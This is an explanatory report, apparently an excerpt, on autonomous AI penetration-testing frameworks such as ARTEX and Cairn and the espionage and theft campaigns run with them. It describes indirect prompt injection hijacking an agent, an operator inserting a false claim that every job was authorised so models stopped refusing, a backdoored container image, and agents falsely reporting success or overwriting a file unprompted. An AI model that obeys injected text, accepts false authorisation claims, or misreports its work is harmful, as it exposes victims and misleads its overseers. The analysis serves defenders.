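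Changes don't always require programming. CyberStrikeAI has a system of "skills", packages of specialised testing knowledge its agents can use, and ThreatBook counted more than 100 built-in templates for the stages of a test. Someone who knows a particular kind of target well can write that knowledge down as a new skill and share the modified version, giving anyone who downloads it the same expertise.

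The tools also spread as container images, which are probably the most convenient route for a beginner. A program like PentAGI depends on many other pieces of software, and installing each one by hand is slow and error-prone. A container image packs the program and everything it needs into a single download, which runs partly isolated from the rest of the computer. Docker is the best-known system for making and running these images. Anyone can upload an image to a public library, and the people who download it usually don't inspect its contents.

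That convenience requires users to trust whoever packed the image. An image contains the finished program, often with hundreds of other components, so checking it takes more skill and time than comparing a fork's source code with the original line by line. When the author has withdrawn the original, as ARTEX's has, users also lose the obvious thing to compare the image with.

### The backdoored ARTEX image

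In November 2026 The Hacker News reported on a Docker image for ARTEX that contained a backdoor, a hidden way for someone other than the user to get into a program. Attackers who ran the image therefore exposed their own systems.

A backdoor in a penetration-testing agent is unusually valuable because the agent needs the keys to the operator's paid AI accounts and accumulates a list of its targets' weaknesses, along with any passwords it finds. If Nadia, the tester from the pottery shop, had installed such an image, whoever planted the backdoor could have learned about the forgotten backup file and the password inside it before she finished her report, and used them to break into the shop's systems. If a criminal had installed it instead, a second criminal could have collected the stolen data without attacking anyone.

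ThreatBook told CyberStrikeAI's users to question the "safety and reliability" of forks. ThreatBook sells the closed edition, so it has a commercial interest in that advice, but the ARTEX image shows that the danger is real.

Genuine copies can be dangerous too. The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026) reports that two security teams showed how a system under attack by ARTEX can run code inside the container where ARTEX keeps its credentials. The flaw that Ransomfeed describes works by indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides text on a web page and the language model reading the page treats it as an instruction. A malicious website can use this to take over the agent testing it and reach data from the operator's other clients. If Nadia used one copy of ARTEX for the pottery shop and a bakery, hidden text on the shop's old test site could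 expose the bakery's data.

Fixes spread less reliably than the program itself. When a developer fixes a flaw in the original, each fork keeps the flaw until its owner copies the fix, and many owners never will. Old container images also keep the flaw until somebody builds new ones.

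## How do the frameworks turn a one-line goal into an attack?

All five frameworks turn a goal into an attack by running a language model in a loop. The model reads a record of the work so far, chooses an action, and the framework adds the result to the record. The frameworks differ mainly in how they divide the work among agents and what they keep in the record.

Attackers who used Cairn in August and September 2026 often started it with only a domain name and a one-line goal, according to Mirko Zorz (2026) in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*.

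### The loop, step by step

In outline, the shared design looks like this:

```
record = goal + target + limits

repeat:
    plan   = model reads record and lists things to try
    action = model picks one of them, and a tool for it
    result = framework runs the tool
    record = record + action + result
until model reports success,
   or plan is empty,
   or run hits a limit,
   or operator stops it
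```

The record begins with whatever the operator types. The model turns a goal such as "find out whether an outsider can read the orders" into a list of things to try and requests a tool for one of them. A scanner can print thousands of lines, so the model or the framework may have to reduce them to the few that matter. Once the output is added to the record, the model reads the record and plans again, so any result can change the plan.

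*Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) divides such systems into a planner, an executor and a perceptor, which takes in the results. In the outline above, the model plans and does much of the perceiving, and the framework executes.

The limits are sentences in the record, and unless a framework adds separate controls, they work only as long as the model follows them.

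### Six turns at a bakery

Nadia, the tester from the pottery shop example, has another customer, a bakery that sells bread to cafés. The owner has signed a contract covering two addresses, the bakery's website and its ordering page. Nadia asks the agent to find out whether an outsider can read a café's order. She tells it to test only those two addresses, change nothing and stop at the first order it can read.

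| Turn | Action the model chooses | Result | New entry in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look at both addresses | The website only advertises bread. The ordering page asks for a password. | Any orders are probably behind the ordering page. |
| 2 | Scan the ordering page for known flaws | The scanner warns that the software looks out of date. | Possible flaw, unconfirmed. |
| 3 | Test the possible flaw | The test has no effect. | Dead end: the flaw is absent. |
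| 4 | Look for pages that open without a password | A delivery sheet for Sunday opens, but it is blank. | The sheet needs no password. No orders seen yet. |
| 5 | Open the sheet for Monday | The sheet lists three cafés and their bread. | An outsider can read orders. |
| 6 | Compare the record with the goal | The record contains a readable order. | Goal met: stop. |

The test at turn 3 failed because the bakery had repaired its software, though the page still showed the old version number. The agent only needs to record that the test failed, not work out why, because the plan from turn 2 still contains other things to try. Without that record, the model's input at turn 4 would still mention a possible flaw, and the model might test it again.

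The agent recovers at turn 5 because the record includes the word "Sunday". There are no deliveries on Sundays, so the blank sheet suggests trying another day rather than that there is nothing to find. Nadia then opens Monday's sheet herself, confirms that she can read it without a password and puts it in her report.

Real runs last much longer. The Cairn operations that Mirko Zorz describes took from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours, and most agents will meet far more than one dead end in that time. Agents directed by Cairn got into a medical imaging application after a day of failed attempts, as Zeljka Zorz (2026) reports in *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks*.

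### Why the record matters, and why it costs so much

A language model retains nothing between requests, so the framework has to send it everything it needs each time. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window, and a two-day test can easily produce more than that. Models also overlook details in very long texts, even when the whole text fits. If the framework dropped the oldest text, the model could lose the goal, the limits or the record of what it had already tried.

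A stored record solves this problem, but the model has to keep rereading it. Models process text in tokens, pieces that average about three-quarters of an English word, and providers usually charge by the token. Suppose each turn adds *k* tokens to the record, and the model reads the whole record at every turn. Over *n* turns it reads

*k* + 2*k* + 3*k* + … + *nk* = *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens.

If each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the record, the model reads about 5 million tokens over 100 turns and about 20 million over 200, so doubling the length of a run roughly quadruples the reading. After 100 turns the record is only 100,000 tokens long, but the model has read the average line about fifty times.

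This helps explain why ARTEX's planning agents used roughly 1.4 billion input tokens in a real attack on a single organisation, as Zeljka Zorz (2026) reports in *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*. That is about a billion words. Much of it was probably the same text read repeatedly, since a record of 100,000 tokens would reach that total after 14,000 readings. The cost may rise more slowly than the token count, because many providers charge less for text that the model has just read.

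Frameworks can save tokens by shortening the record. PentAGI's publisher, VXControl, describes a system that summarises older messages, keeps the latest ones in full by default, and uses a summary only if it is shorter than the original. If a framework kept the text below 20,000 tokens, the model would read at most 4 million tokens over the 200 turns in the example, instead of 20 million. But a summary can leave out a detail that later matters. A summary of the bakery test that said "delivery sheet opens, blank" would have omitted the one word that led to Monday's sheet.

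PentAGI also divides its memory into three parts. Working memory contains the current goal and the state of the task, and episodic memory contains past actions and their results. Long-term memory keeps successful approaches, and the agents search it for cases similar to the current one. They can therefore find a method that worked on one customer's network while testing another's.

### Dividing the work among agents

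ARTEX's planner and worker agents share a graph where, according to Cisco Talos, the framework records assets, findings and progress. A graph is a set of points joined by lines. One point might be a server and another a password, and the line between them would show that the password opens the server. When one worker adds a password, every other agent can use it without a message from that worker.

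Dividing the loop between planners and workers saves time because workers can run in parallel. At the bakery, one worker could have tested the possible flaw while another looked for pages that didn't require a password, so the dead end would not have delayed the search. The division can also save tokens, since each worker needs to read only what matters for its own task. The planner still needs to follow the whole attack, which may be why the 1.4 billion tokens in the ARTEX intrusion came from the planning agents.

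A run can start from one short goal, but a committed attacker may add a good deal of advice along the way. Transcripts recovered by the security company CrowdStrike show that the operator in the same intrusion gave instructions in Chinese at decision points.

Cairn has a similar shared record, and ARTEX's author seems to have taken ideas from Cairn. Wilson (2026) discusses these borrowings in *Solo Pod*, a podcast episode about running ARTEX. If the author did borrow from Cairn, some version of it probably existed before ARTEX came out in July 2026.

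oritera's *Cairn*, the project page of the GitHub account that publishes the program, presents penetration testing as a search. The starting point and the goal are known, and the path between them is not. The agents build that path on a shared board with three kinds of entry:

- A fact is a finding that a worker has confirmed, such as "the delivery sheet needs no password".
- An intent is something to try next, such as "open Monday's sheet".
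- A hint is advice from a person, which the agents read the next time they look at the board.

Cairn's workers have no fixed jobs. At the start, one of them tries to solve the whole problem directly, in case it is easy. After that, a worker either reads the entire board to decide whether the goal has been met and what to try next, or carries out one intent and writes down one fact. Mirko Zorz describes the model as choosing one action at a time, but Cairn can run several workers at once, each with its own intent. They never send each other messages and learn about each other's progress only from the board.

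In *Inside Cairn*, written for the security company NorForge, Snorre (2026) points out that this makes Cairn a general problem-solving engine that people happen to use for hacking. oritera likewise lists mathematical proof among the problems that fit the design. Little in the loop is specific to hacking, so a programmer who has built an agent for another purpose already has much of what a hacking agent needs.

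PentAGI's agents have fixed jobs. An orchestrator receives the goal and passes parts of it to specialists. A researcher gathers information about the target and its known weaknesses, a developer plans the attack and an executor runs the tools inside containers. The program breaks each job into tasks, subtasks and single actions, and an optional planning step gives a specialist three to seven steps before it starts. PentAGI stores every action with its result, so its web page can draw the chain of steps as a diagram. Nadia could use the diagram to trace a finding back to the scan that led to it.

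CyberStrikeAI specialises its agents more than the other frameworks do. Its project page, which Team Cymru quotes, advertises skills, tools and predefined security roles that tell an agent what kind of tester to be. One attacker's copy divided the work among 44 agents in October 2026, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). Investigators from the security company TrendAI identified at least 19 organisations that the platform had tested for weaknesses. For each one, it had produced a report in the same format and an index of the evidence. A criminal can use such reports, which professional testers write for their customers, as a list of targets.

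It isn't clear that 44 agents do better than a few. oritera reports that Cairn, with no predefined roles and no MCP tools, solved all 54 problems in a hacking competition run by the Chinese technology company Tencent and finished third of 610 teams. However, competition problems are easier for agents than attacks on companies, because every problem has a solution and the agent can usually tell when it has found it.

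### HexStrike AI and the tool server

HexStrike AI provides the tools but not the main language model. Its MCP server is a program that offers the tools to any compatible AI application. When an application connects, the server sends it a list of the tools and the inputs each one needs. The application then forwards its model's requests to the server, which runs the tools and returns the output. The model never contacts the target itself, and the server doesn't need to identify the model to run its requests.

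HexStrike AI supplies the line of the outline in which the framework runs the tool, and the outside application keeps the loop going. But HexStrike AI also chooses some of the tools. The security site Darknet's *HexStrike AI* (2025) explains that the server can take a statement of the agent's intent, select a series of tools, run them and combine the results. The model could send a request to check the bakery's ordering page without naming a scanner. TypingMind's *HexStrike AI*, which reproduces the project's own description, lists five steps: connecting the model, analysing the target, running the tests, adapting to the results and writing a report.

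The project says it supports more than 150 tools and has at least 12 agent roles. The website joshuaberkowitz.us compared these claims with the code and found working connections for several standard scanners, which supports the basic design but doesn't confirm every tool on the list. The site also describes how the server should handle failure: it should wait and retry, and turn to a person when a step needs human judgement.

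HexStrike AI adds little new software to the hacking tools it runs, most of which are separate programs that testers already had. Its *hexstrike-ai* package for Kali Linux, an operating system for penetration testers, takes up 2.75 megabytes, about as much as one phone photo. The package separates the part that talks to the AI application from the server that runs the tools, so the two can be on different machines.

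This arrangement makes it easy to change the model. If the company behind an AI application releases a better model, the operator gets a more capable hacking agent without any change to HexStrike AI. ARTEX, by contrast, has its own agents, and the operator uses MCP to give them more tools.

### Where the model runs

The model can run outside the victim's computer. The security company Kaspersky investigated a campaign in which attackers used CyberStrikeAI against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. Zeljka Zorz reports that the language model ran on the attackers' command-and-control server, where it planned the next steps and wrote the commands. The implant, the program the attackers left on the victim's machine, contained no AI and only carried out the commands it received.

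An implant of this kind can be small and ordinary because the victim's machine doesn't have to run a language model. A defender who finds it will learn little about the plan, since the goal, the record and the model's reasoning are all on the attacker's side. Finding no AI on an infected machine also doesn't show that a person typed the commands. The arrangement does depend on the network, so if the implant loses its connection, the agent can no longer receive results or send commands through it.

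PentAGI can use a model that runs on the operator's own hardware or models from more than ten outside providers. With an outside provider, the model runs in the provider's data centre, while the framework runs on the operator's server and its tools connect to the target from there.

Sources disagree about whether ARTEX controls implants itself. TrustedSec calls it both a testing tool and a command-and-control platform, whereas Cisco Talos says it doesn't include a traditional command-and-control program but operators can connect one through MCP. Talos found ARTEX on servers alongside the command-and-control programs VShell and AdaptixC2. Both descriptions may be fair, since an operator who has connected such a program to ARTEX can direct the whole intrusion through ARTEX's agents.

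### How the loop goes wrong

The loop depends on an accurate record, but a language model writes much of that record and sometimes produces false statements. If the bakery agent had written "flaw confirmed" at turn 2, when the scanner had only given a warning, every later plan would have started from that mistake. When workers share a record, the error reaches all of them.

Even at a low error rate, mistakes accumulate over a long run. If each new fact has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, a record of 50 facts has a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one error. Frameworks therefore need to find mistakes as well as avoid them.

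Cairn defines a fact as "confirmed", but this assures less than the word suggests because the worker that carries out an intent also reports the fact. According to oritera, the server only keeps the board consistent. In *The control panel behind a 100-site AI hacking spree has no login*, slabb (2026) ran Cairn with stand-in workers that used no AI model, and the log still recorded a finished intent and a completed opening task. A test mode should behave this way, but the result illustrates that Cairn can mark work as finished when no one has learned anything about a target.

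Testing a finding again can catch such errors, as turn 3 did. TrustedSec notes that repetition improves accuracy only when the model uses each response to refine or reject its idea. An agent that keeps a mistaken assumption can get stuck in a loop. It reads a record that suggests a promising flaw, tries it, fails, and then tries it again because the record still points to it.

PentAGI has several defences against loops. When a worker has made the same tool request five times, or ten requests in total, an optional monitor calls in an adviser agent, which can suggest a different approach. Another agent steps in if a model fails three times to request any tool. A fixed limit ends the work regardless, by default after 100 tool requests for the main agents and 20 for the supporting ones. VXControl reports that supervision doubled the quality of the results in its tests with a small open model,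 but took two to three times the tokens and time. The monitor is off by default, so many operators may run PentAGI without it.

Agents also make a lot of noise, because they work by repeatedly trying things and each attempt can leave a trace in the target's logs. Five workers that each send 20 requests a minute would send 6,000 in an hour, far more than an ordinary customer would. In one ARTEX intrusion that TrustedSec cites from Google's October report, the agent caused hundreds of logged events while trying to run commands on a web server. An operator can make the agents less conspicuous by slowing them down, but loses some of the speed that made them attractive.

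The stopping rule can end a run too early or too late. An agent may report success too early, for example by treating the blank delivery sheet at turn 4 as proof that outsiders could read orders. The model that judges success is usually given only the record, so a false entry can lead it to declare success wrongly. Vague goals make this more likely. Unlike "read one café's order", "assess the bakery's security" has no clear test, so an agent could stop almost anywhere and report success.

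Automatic checks reduce false reports but don't eliminate them. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) tested ARTEMIS, a separate framework that automatically sorts its findings before reporting them. On a university network of about 8,000 machines, it reported nine real weaknesses, and 82 per cent of its reports were valid, so about two of eleven were false.

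An agent can also give up too soon and leave a real weakness unreported. TrustedSec warns that a long run is not necessarily thorough, because agents may never properly examine what different users are allowed to do or whether a business's own rules can be abused. For Nadia this is the more serious error, because the bakery would keep publishing its customers' orders, believing it was safe. Missing the delivery sheet matters less to an attacker with 200 targets, who can try the next company.

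## What did attackers do with ARTEX and Cairn?

Attackers used ARTEX and Cairn mainly to spy on governments and technology companies and to steal passwords and personal data. Investigators have described three espionage campaigns in some detail (two used ARTEX and one used Cairn) and several thefts more briefly. The agents did most of the hacking, but people set the goals and, in at least two of the espionage campaigns, gave the agents information collected or stolen beforehand.

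### Vapor Panda

CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a campaign by Vapor Panda, the company's name for a China-nexus group it first identified in 2021. The campaign began on 17 October 2026, and within 11 days the group had used a single instance of ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries.

CrowdStrike could follow the campaign closely because the attackers sometimes left that instance open to the internet. The instance exposed their tools, their files on targets and transcripts of the agents' work, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026).

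The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) lists the main targets. They include several foreign ministries, the presidency and intelligence bodies of a European country, telecoms companies in the United States, Belgium and the Philippines, and 19 US organisations in sectors from finance to nuclear.

CrowdStrike confirmed post-exploitation at nine organisations, where the attackers installed an implant called BLOODALCHEMY. Bot Mutiny's summary mentions extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, a probable one at a third, and another at an interior ministry in the Middle East. At 12 or more other organisations, CrowdStrike saw the attackers scanning for credentials or password spraying (trying a few common passwords on many accounts).

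Zeljka Zorz writes that the agents tried another route whenever one failed, and that at one pharmaceutical company they escalated their access to an administrator account for the whole enterprise. Trying new routes probably contributed to the 1.4 billion input tokens that the planning agents used in one intrusion.

The attribution is plausible, but it comes only from CrowdStrike, whose report cites no confirmation from a government or a victim, as Bot Mutiny points out. The transcripts contain instructions in Chinese with timestamps in China's time zone, and the foreign ministries among the targets suggest spying more than theft.

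### What Vapor Panda's operator contributed

The framework marked the operator's messages in the transcripts as "human instruction". The operator told the agents to plant webshells, extract administrators' passwords and find out which machines had security software. Trent (2026), in *ARTEX at Scale*, quotes an order to look for a pharmaceutical company's Windows machines that did not run Falcon, CrowdStrike's own product. By working on those machines, the agents could avoid having to defeat Falcon. The order illustrates how the work was divided. The operator decided that the check was worth making, and the agents could carry it out across a large network much faster than a person could.

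The operator contributed more in an attack on a Greek government body. By Zeljka Zorz's account, it went like this:

1. The operator gave the agent a file that someone had exported from the body's mail server in 2022. It contained secret keys that the body had probably never changed.
2. The agent used the keys to pose as an administrator and read staff mailboxes.
3. In one user's sent mail, the agent found settings for the body's VPN, the private connection that lets staff into the internal network from outside.
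4. The agent combined those settings with a VPN key that, according to the operator, came from an email leak in May 2024. That got it into the internal network.

The operator supplied two of the three secrets used in this attack, both more than two years old. The agent found the third and worked out how to use all three together. Without the 2022 file, it would have needed another way into the mailboxes and might not have found one. Timing the intrusion from the agent's first action would leave out the earlier work of whoever obtained the file and the key.

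Vapor Panda's operator clearly made more decisions at this one victim than the two Nadia needed to test the pottery shop with a framework.

### Storm-0940 and the ConnectWise customers

Eight days before CrowdStrike's report, Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) linked ARTEX to another group, Storm-0940. Microsoft considers the group aligned with the Chinese state and says it has been active since 2021. CrowdStrike treats the two campaigns as separate.

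Storm-0940 used ARTEX from at least September 2026 against hundreds of organisations in industries from aerospace to law. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) describes a failed attempt. Over four days ending on 14 October, the agents tried to guess the passwords of 327 accounts at eight organisations. Microsoft recorded more than 151,000 failed logins, peaking at 2,900 in a minute.

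That peak was not typical of the campaign, which averaged about 26 attempts a minute (151,000 over four days). Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, reports that nearly 98 per cent of the activity produced a response that the account was locked. A locked account rejects even the correct password, so only about 3,000 of the attempts can have tested a password.

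The next day the group targeted ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other firms' computers. Customers had given its Cloud Backup service access to their Microsoft 365 accounts so that it could save copies of data such as email and documents. With stolen credentials for the service, the attackers could sign in to those accounts without guessing any passwords. Attacking a supplier to reach its customers is called a supply-chain attack.

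In some customers' accounts, the agents only signed in. In others, they also examined the organisation's user directory, changed who held powerful roles and added credentials for later access. ConnectWise shut down several services on 17 October and began restoring them four days later.

The safest reading of the reports is that the attackers tried to get into more than 2,250 Microsoft 365 tenants, which are separate customer areas, and succeeded with an unknown share of them. Microsoft wrote that Storm-0940 had used ARTEX to "reach" the tenants. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* calls these attempted sign-ins, whereas the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) says that the compromise "enabled access" to the tenants. The FBI probably took its figure from Microsoft,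 so its stronger wording isn't separate evidence of 2,250 break-ins. Microsoft did not say how many customers were compromised, and added that a successful sign-in does not necessarily mean that anyone read or stole data.

Microsoft says that most of the targeting across the campaign failed, but that the group gained lasting, privileged access at "many organizations". In several cases, this took less than three hours from the first targeting.

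The human role is less clear here than in Vapor Panda's campaign. Microsoft says ARTEX needs little human interaction, but neither Kapko nor Greig says what the operator told the agents, or whether a person or an agent obtained the ConnectWise credentials that made the attack on the customers possible.

Microsoft attributed the attacks by matching internet addresses that ConnectWise had published with addresses from its own investigations. The match is good evidence that the same people attacked ConnectWise's customers and the organisations Microsoft was already studying. The claim that those people work with the Chinese state relies on Microsoft's earlier work on the group.

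### Theft and other attacks with ARTEX

The clearest criminal case is a series of attacks on South Korean financial institutions. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (7 October 2026) reported that an attacker it could not identify had stolen data. The FBI describes the attacks as financially motivated and says the attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people. According to a related Bot Mutiny report, the attacker spoke Chinese and left folders open that contained records of sessions with both ARTEX and Claude. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson denied any knowledge of the incidents.

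Criminals have also used ARTEX to steal signing certificates, according to research by the security company Check Point reported in *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates* (Ofonagoro, 2026). Software companies use these certificates to prove that a program comes from them, so a thief can use a stolen one to make a malicious program look like the company's own.

The motive is less certain in a campaign that the cloud-security company Wiz calls ARTEX-Harvester. In *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) link it with varying confidence to activity at more than a dozen organisations between late October and mid-November. They matched activity at different victims partly by a running task number in the agents' labels. The attacker tried many routes at once, including stolen credentials, public sign-up pages and open storage, and attacked one target through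 more than 220 internet addresses.

McCarthy and Ramati describe one successful attack. The attacker began with a stolen login for the victim's private code, then copied the code and the passwords that the victim's automated systems used. Through a second line of attack, the attacker gained full control of a group of machines that ran the victim's applications. The agents had labelled much of this work "pentest", although nobody had authorised a test.

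A September attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), which warns organisations about flaws in their systems, may be the most technically impressive case. According to DIVD, an AI agent acting autonomously used two zero-days to go from first access to full control of a system in 12 minutes. That doesn't include the time the agent spent looking for a way in. DIVD counted more than 450,000 requests and 2,500 scripts, and identified the tool as ARTEX.

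The account above doesn't establish whether the agent discovered the two flaws itself or an operator supplied them, and Bot Mutiny got it from another news site's summary. If the agent did discover them, this was the kind of fully automated zero-day attack that Google had not yet seen in early September.

McCarthy and Ramati warn against treating all "ARTEX" activity as one campaign, because many unrelated people use the program and its hundreds of forks. Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, reports that CrowdStrike saw about 45 attacks using agents of any kind in September and 126 in October, with one day of October left. Part of that increase may come from investigators learning what to look for.

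### The stolen AWS credentials

Jones (2026), in *China-nexus actor uses AI tool in campaign targeting US defense, semiconductor industries*, mentions a separate campaign in which attackers used a penetration-testing framework to steal credentials for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The framework was very probably a fork of ARTEX. The day before, TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* had described a similar campaign, discovered by the security company Arctic Wolf. Those attackers used AntiFox, which a Chinese developer built from version 0.1.1 of ARTEX. The link between the two articles is inferred from their dates and subject.

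Arctic Wolf saw two kinds of attack. In one, the attackers broke into web servers and planted webshells. They searched the servers' files for database passwords and other secrets, and tried to use them to enter the victims' internal databases. In the other, the attackers already had working AWS credentials from elsewhere and used them to map the victim's cloud account, including its databases and storage.

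The agents analysed the compromised systems, looked for passwords and explored the cloud accounts. Arctic Wolf could not determine how the attackers got into the web servers, so what part the agents played in the original break-ins is unknown. Amazon replied that AWS "operated as designed" and that the credentials came from customers' compromised applications. The two accounts are compatible, because an attacker with a customer's valid credentials does not need to break into Amazon.

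Arctic Wolf did not name the attackers. They ran AntiFox on servers rented from Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese provider. Anyone can rent servers there, so this is weak evidence of where the attackers were.

### Cairn and CL-STA-1238

*Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, is the most detailed account of criminal use of Cairn. It covers the 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September, which Unit 42 tracks as CL-STA-1238. The attackers gained access or took data at ten of the organisations.

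Mirko Zorz lists seven targets in the supply chain for semiconductors and advanced manufacturing, three in defence or defence policy, and four human rights and civil society groups. Attempts against 19 organisations were under way within the same two weeks. Unit 42 thinks one person or a small team ran the whole operation.

Four of the victims show how varied the results were:

- At an industry standards body, the attackers obtained dozens of working passwords and could log in as any customer, with control over meetings and votes. They also overwrote a document for a ballot that was in progress.
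- At a US teachers' union, Cairn's logs recorded access to more than a million member records, about 31,000 contacts and staff passwords in scrambled form.
- At a semiconductor company, they guessed a password for a live system, created new administrator accounts and left themselves a lasting means of access.
- A registration page connected to a defence-policy programme gave them about 500 user records, some with military or government email addresses.

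The evidence for these results varies in strength. Unit 42 found the unauthorised accounts at the semiconductor company, but the union's figures come from Cairn's own logs, which can contain mistakes. EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) adds that the findings do not establish that the attackers copied every record they could open.

Overwriting the ballot document is odd for a spying operation, because changing a file risks alerting its owner. An agent may have been testing whether it could write to that location. Nadia told her agent not to change anything at the bakery, but an operator who types only a domain name and a short goal gives no such instruction.

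The short goals also understate how much people did. The operators chose the targets and could step in during a run. Before starting, they had adapted Cairn with a pack of hacking skills that the public version lacks. They had also added a false statement that every job was authorised, after which neither of the Chinese models they used refused. The task for one semiconductor equipment supplier contained the VPN addresses of several sites, the names of user groups and the passwords those groups shared. Somebody had collected all of this before the agent began, as with the old keys in the Greek case.

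Unit 42 has moderate confidence that the campaign collected intelligence for Chinese interests. It bases this on the instructions in Chinese, the use of Chinese AI models and the choice of targets, but says the evidence does not confirm that the Chinese government was involved. The use of Chinese models is weak evidence because people anywhere can use them. The targets mostly suggest spying, although a million union records could also interest a criminal.

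Other people were using Cairn at the same time. Snorre found more than 20 exposed Cairn control panels that were probably involved in malicious activity. Many others appeared to belong to legitimate testers, who were putting their clients at risk by leaving the panels open.

### Why 9 of 200 and 10 of 19 are not success rates

Vapor Panda had nine confirmed victims among 200 targets (4.5 per cent), and CL-STA-1238 had ten among 19 (53 per cent). The investigators were counting different things, so these rates don't show that Cairn works better than ARTEX.

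| | Vapor Panda, with ARTEX | CL-STA-1238, with Cairn |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | More than 200 organisations | At least 19 organisations |
| What counts as a success | Confirmed post-exploitation | Unauthorised access or retrieval of data |
| Successes | 9 | 10 |
| Successes divided by targets | 4.5% | 53% |
| Wider count of successes | About 140 (70%), confirmed or with moderate confidence | – |

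The ARTEX column uses a higher standard for success than the Cairn column. The attackers had got into the systems of Vapor Panda's nine victims, installed an implant and started exploring. Reading 500 records through a registration page, as in the Cairn campaign, would not meet that standard.

Under a looser standard, Vapor Panda's success rate was higher than Cairn's 53 per cent. CrowdStrike told Kapko that about 70 per cent of Vapor Panda's targets were either confirmed victims or showed evidence of a successful intrusion that the company rated at moderate confidence. That is about 140 organisations. Kapko's headline presents all 140 as compromised, which is firmer than the evidence, because moderate confidence means that the evidence points to a break-in but could have another explanation. The true number could be anywhere from nine to about 140, or higher if CrowdStrike missed some intrusions.

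The numbers of targets are not comparable either. Unit 42 could not match every operation to an organisation, so there may have been more than 19 targets. Failed operations may also be harder to match, because they collect less information that identifies the target. If the attackers had failed against six more organisations, the share of targets that became victims would drop from 53 to 40 per cent. Dividing the ten victims by the 25 operations doesn't solve the problem, since the attackers tried some targets more than once.

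Both figures could accurately describe the same attack. Suppose an attacker targets 200 companies, reads private data at 20 of them and installs an implant at nine. An investigator who has the full list of targets and looks for implants will report nine of 200. Another investigator recovers detailed logs for only 19 of the companies, finds that the attacker read private data at ten of them, and reports ten of 19.

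Storm-0940's success rate can't be calculated, because Microsoft published the number of tenants the group reached but not the number it compromised. To compare the frameworks fairly, investigators would need data on every attempt, including failures, and a single definition of success. They would also need similar targets, because a foreign ministry may be much harder or easier to break into than a teachers' union, whichever program the attacker uses.

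## What did attackers do with CyberStrikeAI, HexStrike AI and PentAGI?

Attackers used CyberStrikeAI against schools and universities, an internet provider and organisations in Japan. A server behind a campaign against hundreds of firewalls also ran the program, though nobody has shown that CyberStrikeAI carried out those break-ins. There is little public evidence about the other two tools. The evidence on HexStrike AI consists mostly of criminals' own claims, and the evidence on PentAGI is limited to one attacker who scanned organisations for weaknesses.

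### The FortiGate campaign

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, an attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in more than 55 countries. These firewalls, made by the US company Fortinet, control which traffic can pass between an organisation's network and the internet. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes the attacker as a Russian-speaking person or small group with low to medium skill, who probably wanted money and had no known state backing.

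Some owners had left their firewall's management page open to the internet, protected only by a weak password. The attacker scanned for such pages and tried commonly reused passwords. A second login step, such as a code from a phone, would probably have stopped most of these login attempts. The attacker used no zero-days, and Amazon's investigators saw no use of known flaws in the firewalls.

A firewall's settings file contains passwords for administrators and for the staff's VPN, along with a map of the internal network. The attacker copied these files and used the passwords to enter the networks behind the firewalls. At several organisations, the attacker then copied the complete password database from Active Directory, the system many Windows networks use to manage accounts. The attacker also targeted backup servers. Ransomware gangs often destroy a victim's backups before locking the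 files, but Amazon did not report that this attacker locked any files.

The figure of 600 is for devices. The number of organisations is probably lower, because Amazon found groups of firewalls that seemed to belong to one large organisation or to a company that manages networks for others. However, a break-in at a company that manages networks can put several of its customers at risk. Amazon does not say at how many organisations the attacker got beyond the firewall.

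Inside the networks, the attacker often failed. According to the attacker's notes, most attempts to exploit known flaws in other products failed because the owners had installed patches or closed off the services. The notes on one victim describe its most important systems as "well-protected". The attacker usually gave up on such systems and looked for easier ones.

Amazon could read these notes because the attacker had left them on an open server, along with victims' configuration files and AI-written attack plans. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services, which The Hacker News identifies as Claude and DeepSeek. The attacker used one to write tools and plans, and another for advice when stuck inside a particular network. In one case, the attacker gave an AI service the full layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach more machines.

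### Did CyberStrikeAI break into the firewalls?

Amazon's report does not mention CyberStrikeAI. Team Cymru linked the tool to the report by looking up an internet address that Amazon had published. The server at that address returned a CyberStrikeAI banner, a line of text that identifies a program to other computers. Team Cymru also had records of traffic between the server and FortiGate firewalls.

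The server therefore ran CyberStrikeAI and also communicated with firewalls of the kind the attacker was targeting, but this does not establish that CyberStrikeAI carried out the attacks. Traffic records show which machines exchanged data and when, but not which program on the server sent it. Amazon found that the attacker had separate scripts for mass scanning. A script can also try common passwords on thousands of login pages without an agent, because the routine is fixed.

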